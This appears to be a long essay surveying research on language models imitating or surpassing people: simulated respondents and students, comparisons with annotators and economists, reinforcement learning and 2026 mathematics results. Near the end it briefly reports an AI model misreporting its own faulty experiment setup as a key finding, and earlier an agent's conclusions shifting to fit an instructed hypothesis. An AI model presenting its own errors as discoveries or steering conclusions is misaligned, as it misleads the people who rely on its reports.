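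Aher and colleagues' other three simulations tested behavior that many people share, and the most capable model they tried, an earlier post-trained GPT, did better on these. Like real readers, its simulated people tended to misjudge correct but misleading sentences such as "As Henry whittled the stick that was long and bumpy broke in half." They also tended to reject unfair divisions of money. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 gave electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. The model's training data may have included descriptions of these famous experiments, but Aher and colleagues also tried new misleading sentences and a new obedience scenario.

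A model can reproduce one person's mistake if it has memorized it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in public Java projects. They gave seven models, some base and some post-trained, the code before each faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and corrected versions. On average, a model completed about 151 lines correctly and 149 with a bug, and 44% of its bugs were identical to the original one (83% for GPT-4o). Both versions of a line may have been in the training data, so the models could be recalling a particular file, but it could also be that anyone would be prone to the same mistake on that line.

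### Simulated survey respondents and groups

Researchers now use language models to predict how particular people will answer surveys. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared the answers of 1,052 Americans with those of simulations based on what each person had said about themselves. Because people do not always answer consistently, the participants took the same survey again two weeks later. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the simulations based on two-hour interviews predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as their own earlier answers did. The same paper describes a project called Twin-2K-500, in which simulated people reached an accuracy of 0.717, or 88% of the accuracy of people's own earlier answers, but varied markedly less in their answers than real people. Both projects relied mainly on post-trained models.

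Accuracy and realistic variation can conflict. Suppose 70% of people with a certain background answer yes to a question, and nothing else in their profile helps predict the answer. A model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time but shows no disagreement. One that predicts yes for a random 70% of them gets the variation right but is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). *Mind the Gaps* reports that better matching of the overall distribution can lower accuracy on single answers. A simulation that always gives the most likely answer will therefore tend to erase minority views, mistaken or not.

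Less variation does not guarantee fewer errors. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups with simulated ones whose members started from real participants' beliefs. Both kinds of group discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people get it wrong. The simulated groups ended with identical answers more often than the human groups, and where agreement was nearly total, the answer was mostly wrong. But on a task with no correct answer, the simulated groups agreed less than people did.

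### Imitating weak students and novices

Software that trains teachers or tests exam questions needs simulated students who make realistic mistakes. Asking a capable model to act like a beginner rarely produces such a student. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. The child in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, got 3,982 hours, and converted this to 166 days.

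A person who has not learned a method cannot use it, but a model told to play that person still has the method and may use it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier work in which prompts designed to weaken a model lowered its score without reliably reproducing learners' errors. For example, a student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one makes predictable mistakes, and a model that gets the same number of problems wrong at random would match the student's score but not those mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026) also cites measured mismatches between simulated and real students in how many problems they solve and what kinds of errors they make.

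Novices also repeat their mistakes, because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. *BEAGLE* (2026) counted how often a simulated novice programmer repeated the same type of error. This happened in 7.8% of runs with ordinary prompting, because the model quickly fixed its errors, and in 86.2% with a system built to enforce novice behavior. The paper calls the second figure realistic because it lies between the prompted model's rate and the 92% of an older program that repeats errors by fixed rules. Neither of those rates was measured on real novices, so the 86.2% is not necessarily closer to human behavior.

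Training a model on examples of mistakes works better than prompting it to make them. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites Scarlatos and colleagues, who found that prompted student simulators often lack fidelity and that further training substantially improves them. *PS²* (2026) trains a model to play a low-scoring student using two kinds of artificial errors, misunderstood principles and badly executed procedures. It uses no real students' answers for this step, so the model learns the researchers' idea of a weak student. The Maia chess networks, trained on real players' games, predict many human blunders exactly. Imitating low skill therefore seems less difficult than getting a model to do it on request after it has been post-trained to be accurate and helpful.

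### Which writer a model imitates

The experiments with Codex and false rules fit the view that a base model continues a text the way its likely writers would, but that description is loose. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested responded much more to particular kinds of flaws than to general signs of carelessness. A model could do that by matching patterns in the text, without estimating anything about its author.

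Post-trained models reproduce few of the errors peculiar to individuals, but pretraining probably does not remove those errors. The one base model in the estimation study gave widely scattered answers at temperature 1, as the theory predicts. Post-training or a low temperature removes the scattered guesses. A low temperature keeps any misconception that most writers share, but the later TruthfulQA scores suggest that post-training aimed at truthfulness may remove some of these.

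A more direct test would put the same questions to a large sample of people, a current base model and its post-trained version, sampling both models at several temperatures. Aher and colleagues came closest, but they had human answers to only five questions, and their base model dates from 2020.

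## Comparisons with human annotators and experts

Researchers who study large collections of text often pay people, called annotators, to label it, for example by marking which tweets are about politics. Since 2023, many of them have given the same texts and instructions to a language model and compared its labels with the annotators'. The meaning of such a comparison depends on who the annotators were and how the researchers decided which labels were correct. Nearly all the models had been through post-training, so a good score is only weak evidence about what imitation alone can achieve.

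### Early comparisons with crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, and whether its author wanted to keep or repeal a US law central to content moderation. The study compared the model with crowd workers who had good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. The researchers also trained political science students to label the texts and treated the students' labels as correct. They measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed.

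GPT-3.5 was more accurate than the crowd workers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. On yes-or-no questions of relevance, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. Two runs of GPT-3.5 gave a text the same label 91% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. But two runs of one model can easily agree on a wrong answer, because any systematic error in the model affects both. GPT-3.5 also could not outscore the students, because their labels defined what was correct.

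Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, avoided this limit by choosing a task with a known answer. GPT-4 had to classify a US senator as a Democrat or a Republican from a single tweet. The 500 tweets came from the two months before the 2020 election, and some were hard to classify without background knowledge. One tweet praised an unnamed mother who might soon join the Supreme Court. GPT-4 identified this as a reference to Amy Coney Barrett, Donald Trump's nominee, and correctly answered "Republican".

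Ten crowd workers judged each tweet, and two political scientists judged all 500. Törnberg rejected workers who failed simple control questions or did no better than chance, because the crowd's accuracy in an earlier trial without strict checks had been indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual and the crowd's most common answer. The political scientists were more accurate than most crowd workers, but not more accurate than the crowd's most common answer. GPT-4's average accuracy was nearly the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 1, so its lead did not depend on a low temperature.

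By Cunningham's grades, GPT-4 beat the average person, the pooled answer and the best individual in the study. But that individual may not have been among the best at this task, since neither political scientist specialized in US politics. The tweets had been public since 2020, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports that the later journal version of Törnberg's study also found GPT-4 more accurate and more reliable than both experts and crowd workers.

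### Scoring against imperfect labels

Most labeling tasks have no public record to check against, so researchers compare a model's labels with those of human annotators. These comparisons are easy to misread. Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time.

- Two of them agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which adds up to 58% of the time.
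- A perfect model agrees with any one of them whenever that person is right, or 70% of the time.
- The majority is right when all three are right (0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), or 78.4% of the time.
- An annotator disagrees with the majority only when the other two both outvote them, which happens 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49).

If the researchers use the majority's answers as gold labels, the scores come out as follows:

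| Who answers | Score against the majority |
|---|---|
| A perfect model | 78.4% |
| One of the three annotators | 79% |
| A fourth annotator, also right 70% of the time | 61.4% |

An annotator has an unfair advantage when their own vote helped to form the majority they are scored against. This is why a perfect model seems slightly worse, in the first two rows, than a person who is wrong 30% of the time. The model beats the fourth annotator, whose vote did not count towards the majority, by 17 points. For a fair comparison, researchers therefore have to score each annotator against a majority that excludes that annotator's vote.

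The example also shows that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other (70% against 58%) just by making fewer random mistakes. A person can do this too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six crowd workers labeled German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. An expert then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert averaged 0.65 with individual workers, while the workers averaged 0.47 with each other.

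Labels made by people also limit how much skill a test can reveal. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 14 of the 120 comments, so a model that always gave the expert's answer would score only 88% against the crowd. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that, under their scoring method for categories, a model earns the highest possible score by predicting the annotators' majority vote. In the example with three annotators, such a model would score 100% against the majority while being wrong on more than a fifth of the questions, and a model that answered every question correctly would score lower.

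Gilardi and colleagues counted only the texts on which two students agreed, which makes the gold labels more reliable. If each student were right 70% of the time, the agreed labels would be right 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). This rule also removes many of the hardest texts, where a difference in skill might matter most.

Published results can contain errors that make a correct answer look wrong. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration. The 2014 paper gives one coefficient two stars for statistical significance, but under its own key that coefficient should have one. An agent that gets everything right therefore disagrees with the published table in one place. The chapter *AI and Research Methods* argues that human-made gold labels become less secure as models match or exceed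 people on some tasks.

### Tests that leave an annotator out

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback on chatbots, measured how often models and individual people agreed with the majority preference of other people. Sixteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test chose which of two responses to an instruction they preferred. A worker's choice matched the majority choice of three others 66% of the time. GPT-4's choice matched the majority 68% of the time with one of the best prompts the researchers found.

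GPT-4's lead is small, and part of it may be luck, since the researchers had tried several prompts. If these choices had right answers and people's errors were independent, the 66% would imply that the average annotator was right about 74% of the time. GPT-4 would be right about 77% of the time, which is slightly better but far from perfect. A perfect judge would agree with the majority about 83% of the time.

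GPT-4 was much more consistent than the annotators. Its answers differed from the majority of its own repeated answers 10% of the time, while the comparable figure for people was 35%. Even so, its labels were not better for training. Human judges preferred a chatbot trained on human labels to a reference model 55% of the time, and one trained on GPT-4's labels 50% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues developed a formal test of whether a model can replace annotators, which they call the alternative annotator test:

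1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and how many agree with the person left out.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. The model wins if its own figure is significantly higher than the result.
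5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the example with three annotators, a perfect model would do at least as well as the person left out on 97% of the questions, and that person would do at least as well as the model on 85%. The recommended allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A model somewhat worse than the experts can therefore pass, so passing means that the model is an acceptable substitute, not that it is more accurate.

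Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though sometimes only after seeing worked examples. On the tenth, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o failed to win against any of the three experts. It agreed with the experts' majority on 68% of the pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%. GPT-4o's higher percentage does not show that it matched the experts, because agreement with a majority is not comparable to agreement with an individual.

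Results also varied within datasets. When rating pictures of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test on color-related features but struggled to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border. When rating chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed the test on sensitivity, and all failed it on four of the other nine qualities.

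The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. Like the original test, it relies on agreement, so it cannot detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share.

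### Newer models and attentive coders

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models and people without assuming that anyone's labels were correct. They took one yes-or-no labeling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, labeled the texts separately, as did 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

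They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The results below leave out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Between the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between each model and the people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

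In the studies where people agreed least, each of these models agreed with them more than they agreed with each other. This would be expected if the models made fewer random mistakes, but without a known answer it doesn't prove that the models were more accurate. The human standard was also fairly low. The three coders did not practice the tasks or discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more. The coders agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a text used emotive rhetoric.

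The study also included 165 crowd workers, who labeled 20 texts each and agreed with the three coders much less than the models did. Beating crowd workers, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023, is therefore easier than beating people who read attentively.

Hakimi and colleagues tested labels by using them to train small classifiers to detect hostile comments. Classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, and the GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth as much. There were over six times as many of them, however, so the result does not show that each one was better than a human label. The advantage also depended on asking GPT-5.2 two questions about each comment, first whether it referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 was asked a single overall question. People had difficulty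 with the single question too, and agreed poorly with one another in a pilot.

Some very high scores involve no comparison with people. Haman tested how well 59 models sorted 1,000 artificial social media posts about research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the gold labels 97% to 99% of the time. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had assigned those labels, and Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, then checked the labels personally. The scores therefore measure agreement with stronger models on clear cases.

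Haman's review of earlier research includes several failures by models. Goodall and colleagues found in 2026 that models were far from accurate enough to label ethnographic texts, which describe the customs of different societies. This was true even for features on which human coders strongly agreed, so inconsistent human labels cannot easily explain the result. Kunjar and colleagues found in 2025 that models were consistently worse than human coders at identifying how texts frame an issue. Bojić and colleagues found low reliability among both people and models in judging sarcasm.

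A model with good overall accuracy can still distort a study if its errors follow a pattern. Ashwin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' errors in labeling interviews were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. Suppose a model misses 10% of complaints by men and 30% of complaints by women. A researcher who relied on its labels would conclude that men complain more, even if both complain equally often. Human annotators who missed complaints at the same rate for both groups would not create this difference.

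### Disagreement that is not a mistake

The calculation with three annotators assumed that every question had a right answer. When people disagree for good reasons, the average or majority answer isn't necessarily better than any other. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a two-sentence answer and the other half want a full page. A half-page answer would be the average of their preferences but might suit nobody.

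Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement was concentrated on particular texts. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, models matched a person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts or instructions were ambiguous, but some of these texts may have had a right answer that was hard to find.

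Better instructions can remove some of the ambiguity. In one of the studies, agreement between the three people rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64 when the instructions defined terms more clearly and explained how to treat mixed cases. Several models reached 0.54 or more, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The three people had therefore disagreed largely about what the question meant, and a majority vote would have hidden this.

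Other disagreements remain even when people understand the question. Haman cites 2019 work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showing that people still disagree about what a text implies when there is more context and more raters. Pei and Jurgens found in 2023 that annotators' backgrounds systematically influence their judgments. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed more about whether a comment mentioned immigrants than about whether it was hostile to them. Denoising is useful only for removing errors, but it would also remove these differences of judgment.

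Researchers can keep the disagreement in their results instead. Hakimi and colleagues also scored their classifiers against probabilities that reflected how the annotators split, and the advantage of GPT-5.2's labels remained. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 30 of 100 texts clearly criticize the government and another 10 could be read either way, they would report the share of critical texts as between 30% and 40%.

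### AI agents and human economists

Experts also disagree on tasks much longer than labeling a text. Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 research teams answer one question with the same data. The teams estimated how DACA, a US program for people brought to the country as children, affected their chances of working full-time (Development Impact, *Same data, same research design*). The middle half of the estimates covered a range of 3.1 percentage points, and some estimates were far outside it. When the teams also received a research design and cleaned data, the range narrowed to 2.4 points.

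In 2026, Serafin Grundl compared AI agents with human economists on the same causal inference tasks. The median estimates of the two groups were generally similar, according to *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, a Marginal Revolution blog post that quotes the paper. Estimates varied widely between runs of the same AI system, but the human estimates included more extreme values.

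The agents produced fewer extreme estimates, which suggests that they made fewer unusual choices or gross errors. This does not show that their estimates were closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true effect in a task like this. If the usual method is biased, agents and people who use it will have similar medians that are wrong in the same direction.

Grundl also had three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, review the work. Each compared the same 300 groups of four submissions, one from human researchers and one from each of three AI systems. All three models' average rankings put Codex with GPT-5.4 first, followed by Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the human researchers.

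Two of the three reviewers were judging work by their own model. Opus 4.6 ranked both OpenAI systems above its own, so simple favoritism does not explain the ranking. But all three reviewers may share a bias toward features common in AI-written reports, such as a certain style of explanation, whether or not the analysis is better. Their agreement does not rule this out. Experienced economists who did not know who wrote each submission would provide a more independent check.

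The ranking also compares averages, so it cannot show that the agents beat the best economists. Suppose one human team in ten does better work than any agent and the other nine do worse. People would still come last on average. To test the agents against the best experts, researchers would first have to identify those experts by their results on other tasks.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read Paper Write Code*, checked agents against known results instead of relying on AI reviewers. The agents had to write new code for the analyses in 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The three best agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. Agents can therefore often carry out analyses that experts designed. They cannot beat the experts on this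 test, because the experts' published results are the standard.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They had Claude Code and Codex each analyze 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams. Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as people did. Claude Code tried about three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex.

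Among the human teams, researchers' prior views on immigration were associated with their conclusions. Giving the agents an anti-immigration viewpoint changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Explicitly instructing Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect. The share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed, so comparing only the estimates would have missed the effect.

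## What later training adds to imitation

Most of the models that matched or beat annotators and economists had been through post-training, so their scores don't show how much of their performance came from imitation. Some post-training, such as instruction tuning, is itself imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns by trial and error. It writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a program does the scoring, for example by running code or comparing a result with the known solution, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model trained this way can earn a reward for a solution that no person would have written.

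### The claim that human data sets a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. It says that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. It adds that existing text doesn't contain new theorems and inventions, because they lie beyond what people currently understand.

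Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on human ratings is still limited by human judgment. If an expert judges a health plan by reading it, the model cannot discover a better plan that the expert fails to appreciate. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling" and want rewards that measure results, such as a change in the user's resting heart rate. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

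These arguments differ in strength. A shortage of text would slow progress, but it does not imply a limit at the human level. The argument about new insights is strongest for facts about nature. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago. Such an agent might explain physical events by spirits, and they say people moved beyond such ideas by running experiments. But a new theorem doesn't always need an experiment, because it may follow from published results that nobody has combined. The limit set by raters may also be higher than the level a model can reach by imitation, since people can often recognize better work than they can produce.

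In chess, learning through self-play went much further than imitation. The ChessFormer networks were rated at most about 500 points above the weak players they imitated, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero did not carry over to open-ended problems.

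The opposing claim is that a good enough predictor of human text already exceeds human ability. It draws on Yudkowsky and Sutskever's arguments that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. On this view, pretraining builds the ability and later training mostly brings it out. Experiments are needed to determine whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base version lacks or makes it use its existing abilities more reliably.

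### Success in any of k attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A single attempt can miss something a base model does only occasionally, so they used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right.

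Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far better at a single attempt, but from nine attempts onwards the base model solves more of the problems.

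Yue and colleagues found this crossover on every mathematics benchmark they used. The trained models led when given few attempts, and the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

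A base model could reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions. Among the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 25 correctly, and for 24 of those at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The researchers also tested whether the trained models did worse than the base model only because their answers varied less. The trained models still did worse when their temperature was raised until their output was as varied as the base model's.

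They conclude that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they report that a base model gave high probabilities to its trained version's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. The programming and image tests are less relevant to imitation, because most of them started from models that had already had some post-training.

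Distillation, which trains a model to predict a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. Distillation is a form of imitation, so imitation can add abilities that the demonstrator has. DeepSeek-R1, the demonstrator here, had gained part of its skill through reinforcement learning.

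Pass@k also has a weakness as a measure of what a model can do. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that it shows only that the model can reach a correct solution, not how the model spreads its probability over correct and incorrect ones. One success in 1,000 attempts doesn't help someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce any solution. Whether an ability is "already in the base model" therefore depends on how many attempts one allows.

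### Drawing better answers from a base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions likelier, a better way of sampling should achieve much the same without training. Karan and Du tested this with their method for sharpening whole answers. They aimed to sample each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability. For comparison, they used models trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

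| | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, whole answers sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning added 28.9 points. Sampling from the pretrained model at an ordinary low temperature achieved about two thirds of that gain, and sharpening its distribution over whole answers achieved 87%. The sharpened model also did better than the one trained with reinforcement learning when both had several attempts.

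Sharpening generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, by Karan and Du's estimate. The programming comparison favors sharpening because the reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, that training lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so sharpening had a very low score to beat.

### The dispute in 2026

*Power-SMC* (2026) later sped up sharpening by extending many partial answers in parallel. It matched or beat Karan and Du's method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and ran 7 to 40 times as fast.

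*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* offers a different explanation for these gains. In one run of the faster method, 64 partial answers had only six different beginnings among them, so the final choice was between near-copies. A much simpler procedure, which periodically kept the most probable partial answers and discarded the rest, gave most of the same improvement. A model trained to match the sharpened distribution much more closely beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already fairly good at the task. These results weaken the mathematical account of why sharpening works, but not the main observation that these base models often give a high probability to better answers than the ones they usually produce.

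The same paper reviews findings that are hard to explain if the rewards teach a model new mathematics. One team improved a model's mathematical reasoning with rewards that had little correlation with correctness, or even a negative one. Another team got most of the usual gain from a single training problem. In both cases, the rewards contained too little information to teach much, so the ability must have come largely from earlier training.

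Other researchers have replied that the narrowing is a fault of particular training methods. In 2025, Andre He and two colleagues found that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, mainly raises the probability of solutions the model was already likely to produce, and they proposed rewarding unlikely solutions more. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. A team at Nvidia reported in 2025 that, after prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that its starting version had failed at every attempt. That starting version had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not to a base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curriculum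 training, in which the choice of problems changes as the model improves.

A curriculum could help by making success on hard problems frequent enough to reward. Suppose a hard problem requires three tricks, and a base model uses each of them 1% of the time when it is needed. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone will almost never produce a reward. If the model first trains on easier problems that need one trick each, and this raises those chances to 50%, it will solve the hard problem about once in eight attempts. Within a limit of 1,000 attempts, the trained model has an ability that the base model lacked, since it will almost certainly solve the problem and the base model almost certainly will not. This could still be described as sharpening, because the base model already had all three tricks.

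Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability and what counts as a more reliable version of an existing one. For small models and short training runs, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. That evidence is less informative about the leading models, whose developers can train for much longer and on much longer tasks.

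### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematical research is the clearest case of AI systems doing what no person had managed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI systems solved some of them alone and others with people.

Many of the year's results came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI released ten earlier results, it had not said how many attempts failed.

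One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros are complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that the real part is always 1/2. Before this year, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges of that range. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the range. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on November 20, working with internal Claude models.

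Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so polling people or picking the best-informed person can't supply it. A system that solves one reaches Cunningham's super-strong grade on that question, but it may do so by combining what different people know. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also introduces a new technique. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative" and recognized in them a favorite trick of his, along with two papers that use it.

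This resembles skill generalization, but it goes far beyond the laboratory task of linking a film to its writer's awards. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in these papers could use them to do many new things.

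### What the results show about training

These achievements refute the idea that a system that starts from human text can never surpass people at research, but they do not show that imitation alone is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page introducing the model, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions. The 372 results came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Leech and colleagues note that the company published its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the results.

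Computation at the time of answering also accounts for some of the success. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that nearly all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. But the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure. A model that works for that long can try an approach, find the flaw and start again. Its base version might have learned the same mathematics but become incoherent long before the end.

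Both sides of the debate about human data can therefore cite these results as support. Silver and Sutton could point out that software can check formal proofs, which makes mathematics well suited to learning from experience. Their opponents could reply that the methods came from published papers and that later training only taught the model to keep using them. To separate the contributions of pretraining and later training, researchers would have to give the base version of the same model the same problems and number of tokens, and use a proof checker to identify any successful attempts. They would also need to know whether the pretraining text included the output of models trained by reinforcement learning, because even the base version would then have learned partly from the results of that training.

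### Work that software cannot check

The same generation of models did much worse at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings.

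In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people grade each piece of a model's work against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and any score below 100% means a person still has to fix the work. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

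The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also sets the standard, so a model cannot score higher than a satisfactory employee, even if its work is better in some way the list leaves out. Mistaking a faulty setup for a discovery would still be an error under any other standard.

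The contrast with mathematics fits Silver and Sutton's view that abilities grow fastest where a model can learn from reliable rewards. Imitation could also explain it. Mathematicians publish their finished arguments in full, but little text records how people at a research institute choose projects or decide that a chart is too cluttered, so a model has fewer examples of that work to imitate.

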